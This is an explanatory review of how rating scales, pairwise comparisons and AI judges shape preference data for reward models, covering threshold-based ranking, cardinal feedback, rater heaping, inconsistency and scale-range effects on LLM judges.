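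The theorem gives a smaller upper bound on overfitting, but it doesn't predict how much more accurate the reward model will be. Consistent labels can still violate the assumption, since annotators who always round 0.8 to 1 produce labels that are biased but have no noise. Liu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when a model learns from another model's soft labels, which reduce noise but pass on the teacher's errors. In their training runs, a program drew the labels with the required probabilities, so they didn't test whether people satisfy the assumption.

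### Why varied thresholds help, and what they cost

Differences between raters' thresholds also make it possible to rank many answers from coarse ratings. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) considers $n$ items with fixed scores between 0 and 1, and raters who can only approve or reject. Each rater approves every item that scores above their own threshold. All raters perceive the same scores and make no mistakes, but the developer knows neither the scores nor the thresholds.

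Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If every rater has a threshold of 0.55, they all approve the same two answers, and adding more raters reveals nothing new. A rater with a threshold of 0.3 separates the two weakest answers, and one with a threshold of 0.7 separates the two strongest, so raters with these three thresholds can together establish the whole order. In general, only a rater whose threshold lies between two scores can put those two answers in order.

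Items with close scores take the most raters to rank. With evenly spread thresholds, it takes on average 10 raters to find one whose threshold falls in a gap of 0.1, and 1,000 raters for a gap of 0.001. If the scores are random too, the average number of raters needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even with only two items, because near-ties are rare but require so many raters. Any particular set of distinct scores still requires only a finite number.

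Villemaud and colleagues therefore study nearly perfect rankings and prove that these need on the order of $n^2$ raters. A simple count gives the same result when scores and thresholds follow the same distribution. If all $n$ scores and $m$ thresholds are sorted together from lowest to highest, every arrangement of the two types is equally likely, as in a shuffled deck of $n$ red cards and $m$ black ones. Two neighboring items remain unordered if no threshold falls between their scores, and on average there are $\frac{n(n-1)}{n+m}$ such pairs. For 100 answers, 100 raters leave about 50 neighboring pairs unordered, 1,000 raters leave 9, and 10,000 leave about one. To keep that number near one, $m$ has to grow like $n^2$.

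Sorting the same 100 answers takes fewer than 700 comparisons, on the order of $n \log n$. Comparisons don't depend on thresholds, so any rater can order any two answers. With ratings, the developer can't tell whether a rater's threshold is useful until that rater has rated something. Villemaud and colleagues propose a search in which each new rater starts with an answer in the middle of the current ranking, then moves up or down after each rating, depending on the result. Once the search finds the group of unordered answers around the rater's threshold, the rater rates all of them. They estimate that this takes roughly $\log n$ ratings per rater.

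A finer rating scale reduces the number of raters needed, but only by a constant factor. A five-point scale gives each rater four thresholds, and if these are independent, the number falls from 10,000 to 2,500.

The position of the thresholds also matters. If all the answers score in the top half of the range but the thresholds cover the whole range, the developer needs twice as many raters. If no rater has a threshold above 0.9, the ratings can't separate the answers above 0.9. When nearly all of a strong assistant's answers are acceptable, the developer will therefore probably learn more by asking "Is this answer excellent?" than "Is it acceptable?"

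The contrast between $n^2$ and $n \log n$ probably exaggerates the practical advantage of comparisons, because it assumes that people compare even nearly identical answers without error. If 51% of judges would prefer one answer in such a pair, it takes about 10,000 votes to be reasonably sure which answer is ahead. A reward model also learns about each answer from similar ones, and neither count includes this.

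Ratings can also show how far apart answers' scores are, whereas error-free comparisons show only their order. If raters' thresholds are evenly spread, the share of raters who approve one answer and reject another equals the difference between the two scores. In the example with four answers, 30% of raters approve the answer with a score of 0.9 but reject the one at 0.6, and 10% approve the one at 0.6 but reject the one at 0.5.

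### Which prompt matters more

Those distances matter when a developer has to trade off performance on one prompt against performance on another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can always choose the developer's preferred language model if its only data is which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

Two prompts are enough to prove this. Suppose model 1 gives a better answer to a question about a medicine dose, model 2 writes a better product description, and the two models are otherwise identical. A hospital and an advertising agency agree on both comparisons, but the hospital prefers model 1 overall and the agency prefers model 2. Their datasets are therefore identical, with one win for each model. An algorithm will return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because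 the hospital and the agency would agree on those too.

In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, one model avoids a critical error, an improvement worth 100, and a second model is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is better by 99.6 in total.

Adding up values like this is legitimate if the developer's preferences over models satisfy the standard decision-theory axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The rewards are then fixed except for a constant that may differ between prompts and a single multiplier shared by all of them. Comparisons within prompts determine much less, because multiplying the rewards for the medical prompt by 1,000 and leaving the others alone wouldn't change any of those comparisons but could change which model is best.

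The theorem matters only when improving the answer to one prompt means worsening the answer to another. If one of the available models gives the best answer to every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may come from noise or overfitting, so the share of unavoidable trade-offs could be lower.

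The Bradley–Terry model infers magnitudes from how often people disagree, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair of responses. They add that even unlimited votes wouldn't solve the problem described earlier, that trivial and vital improvements can both be near-unanimous. Bradley–Terry rewards would measure importance if the noise in people's judgements, in the same units as importance, were the same size on every prompt. Suppose instead that correcting a spelling mistake is worth 0.2 and the noise is 0.04, while correcting a dose is worth 100 and the noise is 20. The ratio of worth to noise is 5 in both cases, so 99.3% of judges choose the corrected version of each, and the model gives both corrections a reward gap of 5.

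The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of comparison, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*. A developer could settle the two-prompt case by asking whether an annotator would rather correct the dose or the spelling. With more prompts, the developer would have to ask about bundles, such as one dose correction against a hundred spelling corrections, which amounts to measuring magnitudes indirectly.

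Graded comparisons partly solve this problem. If a developer scores "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, the medical improvement correctly beats the two small ones by 3 to 2. But a rival with four small improvements would win by 4 to 3, although those improvements are worth only 0.8 in total. Whitfill and Slocum similarly object to rating scales because a score of 5 need not be five times as good as a score of 1.

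Given exact magnitudes for all responses to all prompts, a reward model fitted with squared error provably leads to the best available model. One proposed way to get these magnitudes is to ask annotators how much they would pay for an improvement. The guarantee then holds only if those amounts reflect the developer's priorities and each extra dollar represents the same amount of value.

### When the average rating picks the wrong answer

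Absolute ratings avoid within-prompt comparisons, but their averages can mislead even when all raters have the same thresholds. Suppose two raters use a three-point scale with thresholds at 4 and 8. Both perceive answer A's quality as 7.5 and give it a 2. One perceives answer B's quality as 8.1 and gives it a 3, while the other perceives it as 4.1 and gives it a 2. B has the higher average rating, 2.5 against 2, but the lower average perceived quality, 6.1 against 7.5. The scale turns the small difference between 7.5 and 8.1 into a full point and hides the large one between 4.1 and 7.5. Adding more raters with the same mix of opinions would not change the averages.

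Economists have debated this problem in research on happiness, where surveys typically ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument goes further than the example above because they treat happiness as having an order but no natural unit. Without a natural unit, even if we could observe the latent values 4.1, 7.5 and 8.1 directly, we could relabel them 1, 2 and 4 without changing their order, and B would then have the higher average, 2.5 to 2. The new numbers would suit someone who thinks an excellent answer is worth far more than a good one.

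The order of two groups' averages stays the same under every relabeling only if one group has at least as large a share of its ratings above every cutoff, and a larger share above at least one. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because B has more ratings above 8 and A has more above 5.

In a 2016 draft of the paper, Bond and Lang give a short proof that dominance nearly always fails under the usual statistical models. These assume that latent happiness in each group follows the same kind of curve, such as a normal distribution, with a center $m$ and a spread $s$. The cumulative curves of the two groups meet at

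$$u^* = \frac{m_2 s_1 - m_1 s_2}{s_1 - s_2}$$

This number is finite whenever the spreads differ, so one group has a larger share above some cutoffs and a smaller share above others. Some increasing transformation of the scale therefore reverses the averages. Two groups are very unlikely to have exactly equal spreads.

They illustrate this with two invented groups.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
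|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. If we place the thresholds at 0 and 1 and fit normal distributions, B has the higher mean, 0.60 against A's 0.50. But B also has the larger spread, 0.68 against 0.59, and the cumulative distributions cross at the 13th percentile. If we stretch the bottom of the scale with the transformation $-e^{-cx}$, A has the higher mean once $c$ exceeds about 1.75.

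Bond and Lang applied such transformations to nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results. They stress that their argument applies to any continuous quantity measured in a few ordered categories, which would include answer quality.

### The replies from happiness research

The best argument against Bond and Lang is that a reversal requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, while existing evidence suggests they use it almost linearly (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*). The invented groups show how strong the non-linearity has to be. With $c$ at 1.75, each unit of happiness counts nearly six times as much as the unit above it.

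Kaiser and Vendrik also offer a simple test of whether any increasing set of scores for the categories would reverse the result. None would for the invented groups, because B has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one. Bond and Lang's reversal depends on how unhappy people are within the bottom category, which the survey didn't measure. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals highly speculative. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

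A reversal is possible in US data from 1973 to 2006. As income per person rose, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell, so whether average happiness rose or fell depends on the scores assigned to the answers. The average rose only if the gap between the lowest and middle scores was more than 2.11 times the gap between the middle and highest scores, and no set of scores made the rise statistically significant.

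A result that passes the relabeling test doesn't depend on the numbers attached to the categories, but differences within the categories could still reverse it. In the example with thresholds at 4 and 8, B's ratings of 3 and 2 beat A's ratings of 2 and 2 under any increasing scores, yet A has the higher average latent quality.

The plausibility argument is also weaker for chatbot answers than for happiness. Counting each step down as six times worse than the previous one seems extreme for life satisfaction, but less so when the lowest category contains both confusing answers and answers that give dangerous doses.

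*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) tested the plausibility argument on a large scale. In its experiments, people's use of survey scales was only mildly non-linear. A later version covers more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. Allowing for non-linearity rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, but even modest non-linearity substantially changed the relative sizes of effects. If the same is true of annotators, a reward model trained on average ratings will usually rank answers correctly but may well get the sizes of the reward gaps between them wrong.

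Other economists accept the problem and look for additional information. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses response times, because people answer faster when their latent value is further from a threshold. The paper confirms this effect in an online survey experiment. An instant 3 therefore suggests a value well above 8. A slow 2 is ambiguous, because the value could be just above 4 or just below 8.

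Another option is to compare medians, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2022) does. An increasing transformation can't change which of two groups has the higher median. This would be risky for reward modeling, because a median ignores how bad a minority thinks an answer is, and sometimes only a minority of annotators notice a dangerous error.

### Different winners from the same raters

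The four results concern different quantities, which can favor different answers even when measured perfectly. Suppose a third rater joins the example with thresholds at 4 and 8 and also perceives A at 7.5 and B at 8.1.

| Quantity | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the three-point scale | 2.0 | 2.7 | B |
| Share of raters who prefer it | 33% | 67% | B |
| Average latent quality | 7.5 | 6.8 | A |

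Liu and colleagues' theorem is about estimating the 67% vote share from as few labels as possible. Vote shares have a natural scale from 0 to 1, so Bond and Lang's objection about arbitrary units doesn't apply to them. Finer unbiased labels would let the developer estimate that share with fewer labels, but A would still have the higher average latent quality. Exact vote shares wouldn't solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem either, because the correct dose and the correct spelling would each win nearly every vote.

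Villemaud and colleagues assume that raters perceive the same quality but have different thresholds. Under that assumption, no rater gives the better answer a lower rating, so its average rating can't be lower either. A reversal requires raters to disagree about the answers' quality, as the raters in the table do despite having the same thresholds.

Their result in favor of comparisons is also compatible with the impossibility theorem. Comparisons are an efficient way to find the order of answers to one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer already knows this order for every prompt, and show that these orders still don't determine which model is best.

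Comparisons are therefore enough to pick the best of 30 answers to a prompt. But training a language model on many prompts requires reward gaps that mean the same thing on every prompt, and within-prompt comparisons cannot guarantee that, no matter how many are collected.

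## How human raters use the scales

Ratings tend to cluster at a few values. In one pilot study, more than 85% of the ratings on a five-point scale were 1 or 5. On a 100-point slider, ratings clustered at the two ends and at the slider's starting position. The interface, the raters' habits and the quality of the responses can all produce such clusters, and the counts of each rating alone rarely show which did.

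### The recorded answers

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report that 22% of the pairs averaged to zero and 33% to "slightly better". The published mean and standard deviation imply that about 28% averaged to "better" and 17% to "much better". A developer who kept only the two strongest levels, as Llama 3's team did, would keep about 45% of this dataset. These are shares of rounded averages, so individual votes may be distributed differently.

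The same six answer options produced different results in most of HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Dataset or subset | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near zero |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better", on both sides |
| HelpSteer3, science and engineering | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better", on both sides |
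| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near "better", on both sides |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero |

ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts from ShareGPT were easier and produced more similar answers. Neither explanation fits every row. Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where results near zero were the most common, although it might have changed its training between the two projects. The code prompts came from ShareGPT too, but answers to coding questions might differ more because code either works or doesn't. A developer could test the explanation about training by giving the same pairs to both companies.

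The most extreme clustering appears in *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to ask good questions about research papers. Annotators first rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. After a quarter of the annotations, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the study switched to yes-or-no labels. That was probably reasonable for these criteria, since a question either refers to a specific result in the paper or doesn't. The annotators were the study's authors, so the pilot is weak evidence of how hired raters would use a five-point scale to judge something more gradual, such as clarity.

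*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest set of slider ratings covered here. Nearly 1,400 people talked with 21 language models and scored 68,371 responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The scores spike at 1, 50 and 100 and are smooth in between. Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to people who left the slider where it started, and suggest that hiding the number may explain the smoothness elsewhere. A score of 50 can therefore mean "average", "no opinion" or "skipped".

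People are often said to give more positive than negative feedback, but most of the positivity in PRISM may come from which models they rated. In the opening turn, where up to four randomly chosen models answered, most people's scores centered near the middle of the scale or slightly above it. The conversation then continued only with the model they had scored highest, and scores skewed strongly upwards. Participants also rated how well that model performed, but not the others, and their average ratings ranged from 64 for creativity to 85 for safety.

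### How to detect favored numbers

Raters who can see or type numbers tend to prefer round ones. Political surveys often use a "feeling thermometer", which asks how warmly people feel towards a politician on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers cluster on multiples of ten and on any values the survey labels. When surveys ask for a probability in percent, 50 is especially common, because some people use it for an even chance and others for "I don't know".

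The simplest check for heaping is to count final digits. If the true distribution is smooth, about 10% of scores should end in each digit from 0 to 9. The count should exclude the ends of the scale, because many scores of 0 or 100 may be sincere.

Demographers use a similar check, Whipple's index, to find out whether people round their ages in a census. They count the ages from 23 to 62 that end in 0 or 5, which make up exactly a fifth of that range. The equivalent for a scale from 0 to 100 is to use the scores from 3 to 97, of which 19 out of 95 are multiples of five:

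$$W = 100 \times \frac{5 \times \text{number of scores from 3 to 97 that are multiples of 5}}{\text{number of scores from 3 to 97}}$$

An index $W$ of 100 means no preference for multiples of five, and 500 means that raters used nothing else. If 320 of 1,000 scores are multiples of five, the index is 160. Raters who don't round would still land on a multiple of five 20% of the time, so the share of rounded answers is $(W - 100)/400$, or 15% in this example. If a slider starts at 50, one should also leave out the scores from 48 to 52, which removes the untouched sliders and keeps the expected share of multiples of five at exactly a fifth.

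The index estimates how many answers are rounded but not which ones. It also can't distinguish people who round to fives from people who round to tens, because doing that requires a model of rounding behavior.

Final digits are no help on a five-point scale. There, one can calculate the effective number of categories from the share $p_k$ of answers in each category:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

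The sum of the squared category shares is the probability that two ratings drawn at random are the same, and the effective number of categories is 1 divided by that sum. If raters use five categories equally often, the sum is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. In the IntelliAsk pilot, the effective number was at most 2.7 out of 5, because 85% of the ratings fell into two categories. The HelpSteer2-Preference results, including the zeros, have an effective number of about 6.3 out of 7.

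We can roughly estimate the number of effective categories in HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores from the share of ties. Wang and colleagues found that one response scored higher in 33.9% of pairs and the other in 39.3%, leaving 26.8% tied. If the two scores in a pair were unrelated, that would mean 3.7 effective categories. The real number is probably somewhat higher, since answers to the same prompt tend to receive similar scores.

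A high effective number of categories doesn't show that the ratings are informative, because people clicking at random would use every category equally. Researchers have to ask raters the same question twice to find out whether they can distinguish the steps.

### Repeated ratings

PRISM happens to include a small test of how consistently people use the scale. In 44 cases, the same participant scored identical text at least twice, usually because two related models had given the same answer. The median difference between the scores was 1 point out of 100, but the mean was 5.8, and a quarter of the differences were 6.25 or more.

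These figures don't fit a normally distributed error in each score, because a mean difference of 5.8 would imply a standard deviation of about 5 points, while a median difference of 1 would imply about 1 point. Most participants evidently gave nearly the same score, and a few gave very different ones. The usual correction for noise, which assumes the same error size for everybody, would understate the reliability of most scores and overstate that of the rest.

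Kirk and colleagues recommend treating differences below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties, which would leave the 100-point slider with about 10 to 20 usable steps. The true number may be even lower, because nearly all the identical answers appeared in the same turn of the conversation, and a participant who noticed could match the sliders. A better test would repeat the answer days later.

Repeated ratings also need careful interpretation when raters round. Someone whose opinion varies between 66 and 74 but who always rounds to the nearest ten gives 70 every time, so the scores are perfectly consistent because they are coarse. Similarly, one PRISM participant twice rated a response that was just a question mark and gave it 1, the lowest possible score, both times. That agreement tells us little about how precisely the participant scores ordinary answers.

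### Lenient and strict raters

Scores for identical text varied far more between people than when the same person rated it again. In 40 cases where at least two participants scored the same answer to the same prompt, their scores were on average 35 points apart. Eight people rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" to a greeting, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Since the text was the same, the differences must come from the raters' standards, their use of the slider or their expectations of a greeting.

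Strictness, like rounding that always goes down, does no harm when a developer compares only scores by the same person. When a developer uses absolute ratings from different people, strictness matters if strict and lenient raters rate different kinds of answers. Suppose lawyers give a good answer 50, while cooks give an equally good one 80. If lawyers rate all the legal answers and cooks rate all the recipes, the reward model learns that legal answers are 30 points worse than equally good recipes.

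A common remedy is to subtract each rater's average score and divide by that rater's standard deviation. The division corrects for raters who use only part of the scale. If one rater scores everything between 40 and 60 and another between 0 and 100, the same difference in quality may look five times larger in the second rater's scores.

Normalizing each participant's scores can also remove real information. Kirk and colleagues point out that a person with low scores may be a harsh rater or may belong to a community that the models serve badly. In the second case, normalizing hides the problem. PRISM can't separate the two explanations because participants wrote their own prompts. Normalizing made no difference to the ranking of the 21 models, but PRISM sent each opening prompt to randomly chosen models, so strict and lenient participants were spread across all of them. A reward model learns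 from individual answers, and differences in strictness may not average out at that level.

Developers can separate a rater's strictness from an answer's quality by having several people rate the same randomly assigned answers and recording who gave each rating. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that preference datasets don't reliably include rater identifiers, and none of these corrections is possible without them. They also propose that stressful working conditions may shift a person's standards. This is plausible, but their paper has no measurements, only a plan for testing it.

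Differences in how often raters use the extremes also affect reliability statistics. In HelpSteer3-Preference, agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.857 for the multilingual subset and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the others. Most of this gap could come from the narrower spread of the multilingual preferences rather than from greater disagreement. Their standard deviation was 1.7, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 for the other subsets. Weighted kappa compares the squared disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance, which grows with the spread of the answers. If two raters' answers have a mean squared difference of 1, kappa is 0.875 when the answers have a standard deviation of 2.0 and 0.83 when it is 1.7.

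### Answers without a settled opinion

Some ratings may not express an opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from survey research to preference data. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. He concluded that many respondents had answered without having a stable attitude, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

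Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 on separate occasions to a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so either score may be sincere.

They examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored an identical exchange with the same model at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages therefore describe only large discrepancies. Kirk and colleagues found a median difference of 1 point in a different set of 44 cases. A discrepancy counts as a non-attitude when the text gives no plausible basis for a preference, so the finding that all discrepancies on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely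 from the definition.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example is a participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They treat this person as having no real preference about greetings, which seems right. But the PRISM slider starts at 50, so the participant may not have moved it when giving that score.

The broader rates of inconsistency are hard to interpret. Of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges in PRISM, 20% had scores from the same person that differed by at least 15 points. Yet the median participant was reportedly inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both can be true only if the more consistent participants contributed most of the pairs, or if the median leaves out people with no inconsistencies.

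A second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, provides cleaner evidence. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second wording sounds more like ordinary engineering, so the annotator may have misunderstood it rather than lacked an opinion. Either way, a reward model trained on these ratings learns that a dangerous request is harmless when phrased technically.

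Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale's upper limit could also explain the result, because an annotator who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict annotators will therefore look more consistent even if they pay no more attention. Filtering by consistency would then partly mean removing lenient annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

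Annotators who have no opinion and choose at random shrink the reward gaps estimated from comparisons. Suppose 70% of the people with an opinion prefer response A. If everyone has an opinion, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0.85. If 30% have none and choose at random, A's share falls to 64% and the gap to 0.58. Gaps shrink most on questions that few annotators care about or understand. A difficult medical question could therefore get a smaller gap than a matter of taste, even if the people who understood it agreed just as strongly.

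### When equal scores are real

A cluster of equal scores may arise because raters round their scores or because the responses are equally good. No feature of chatbots would make many answers worth exactly 70 and few worth 69 or 71, so an excess at 70 almost certainly comes from the raters. A cluster at the top of the scale is much harder to interpret, because a strong model might really produce many answers that deserve full marks. Similarly, many answers might really belong in the middle category of a five-point scale.

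Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a study based on 132 publications and ten interviews, warn that annotators can agree because they all misread a concept in the same way. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this error either, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time.

Researchers can test whether a scale is too coarse by showing raters two responses with the same score and asking which is better. If 80% choose the same one, the scale missed a difference in quality. The direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference probably revealed many such differences between equally rated responses. An even split is harder to interpret because the responses may be equally good or raters may have strong but opposing preferences, so raters should also say how large the difference is.

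## How AI judges use the scales

Researchers can have a language model rate a response from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 100, changing only the scale in the instructions. The model won't remember the first rating, whereas a person probably would. These tests matter for preference data because language models now supply many of the labels that people once gave. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes developers using AI judges both to score benchmarks and to provide training rewards.

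### Favorite numbers

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100. The 64,000 scores peaked at 90, 95 and other round numbers, and the models hardly used the range below 60. GPT-4 agreed best with experts on a scale from 1 to 10, where the rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.43, compared with 0.34 from 1 to 5 and 0.38 from 1 to 100.

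Researchers can also look for heaping in the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang and colleagues tested a scale from 1 to 99 as well as the nine-point scale described earlier. On the longer scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2% each. The 19 multiples of five therefore received about 68% of the probability, compared with 19% if every score were equally likely. That corresponds to a Whipple's index of about 340, or rounding in roughly 60% of scores.

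The most extreme case comes from a mock Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI models grade the same 15 answers as three human examiners, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. Across all 150 exam answers, the only other scores it used were a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, but the researchers conclude that it had reduced the scale to something like pass and fail.

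The official rubric suggests a more specific explanation. Graders choose a quality band and then a score within it, and 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 are the midpoints of four of the bands (1–2, 2–5, 5–6 and 7–8). The model probably picked a band and took its middle. If so, its scores contain no more information than the bands, and a reward model trained on them would learn a four-point gap between answers that may differ only slightly. Other models on the panel used much more of the scale.

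### Changing only the range

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, asked GPT-5-mini for a score between a minimum and a maximum, and changed only those two numbers. The model judged 2,284 of its own answers to questions on math, science, coding, general chat and following instructions. To compare ranges, Kim and colleagues converted each raw score $s$ to its position between the two ends:

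$$S = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

On a scale labeled five-point, which runs from 0 to 5, the judge gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. When scores were converted to a 0-to-100 range, many answers that got 100 on the first scale got 80 on the second, because 7.0 is only 80% of the way from 6.2 to 7.2. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, the judge gave 7.0 in 77.9% of cases, and those scores converted to 100.

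An unusual maximum doesn't always cause this problem. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the most common score was 2.04. Kim and colleagues suggest that the problem arises when a number the judge tends to use lies well below the maximum, but they don't know why the judge adapts to some ranges and not others.

Scores also differed between ordinary scales, not just on impractical ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. When converted to 100 points, scores given on scales from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 100 differed by more than 10 points for 5% of the answers to one set of math problems and 24% of the answers in a test of instruction following. Rounding alone can't explain these differences, because a step on the shorter scale equals 20 points and rounding to the nearest step moves a score by at most 10. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge GPT-5.6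 Luna repeated its verdict in only 71 of 82 cases when the scale stayed the same.

The choice of range had less effect on rankings. GPT-5-mini also judged answers from eight models on six scales, and the models' average scores came out in the same order every time, but the gaps between them varied more. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chat prompts, GPT-5-mini led GPT-OSS-120B by 5.3 points and GPT-4o-mini led Gemma-3-12B by 2.0 when the judge used the scale from 0 to 5. When it used the scale from 0 to 100, the leads were 3.0 and 2.9. The first lead was therefore more than twice the second on one scale and about the same size on the other, though chance may account for part of this difference.

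Defining the ends of the scale can help. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. Without this instruction, 65% of the math scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. With it, 3% did. For the chat prompts, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. A math answer can be fully correct, but the instruction doesn't define perfect advice.

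The choice of range also affects some judges' scores more than others'. Kim and colleagues compared scores on a 0 to 5 scale with scores on a 0.74 to 1.48 scale. The difference exceeded 10 points for 5% of answers with Qwen3.7-Plus, 13% with GPT-5.4 and 99% with Llama-3.1-8B. Scores also varied with the language of the instructions. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, it gave the maximum 34% of the time with English instructions and 14% with Chinese ones. Developers who pool scores from several judges or languages therefore face the same problem as those who pool lenient and strict human raters.

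### Taking the mean instead of the top score

Software that reads an AI judge's verdict normally keeps the most likely score and ignores the others. If the provider reveals the probabilities, developers can use all of them by taking the mean:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed scores add up to 1. Suppose a judge rates two responses on a nine-point scale.

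| Response | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7 | 7.2 |
| B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 7 | 6.7 |

The most likely scores tie, but the means put A half a point ahead. Averaging over the judge's uncertainty breaks the tie, just as averaging over human raters who disagree can. The mean also reduces heaping. A judge that assigns a probability of 60% to 80 and 40% to 90 has a mean of 84, a number it would rarely write. But the mean adds nothing when the judge is almost certain of one score, and it can't correct a judge that puts nearly all its probability on 7.0 when the range ends at 7.2.

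Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Across four AI judges, two benchmarks and several ways of asking, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each response separately and without explanation, the mean raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

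Nearly all of this improvement comes from breaking ties. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so Llama-3.1-8B's 69% accuracy on the 35% of pairs that had tied adds about 0.35 × (69 − 50), or 6.7 percentage points. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

Using a finer scale was less effective at avoiding ties than taking the mean. When Wang and colleagues moved from 9 options to 99, the share of pairs on which GPT-4o's most likely scores tied rose from 17% to 20%, presumably because both responses often received the same round number. Means rounded to the nearest whole number tied on only 3% of pairs.

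In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's scores contradict its own direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using a 100-point scale and taking the mean reduced these conflicts from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. Taking the mean on the original five-point scale reduced them to 17.1%, so most of the improvement didn't require a finer scale. With GPT-4o, taking the mean alone achieved slightly less than half of the total reduction.

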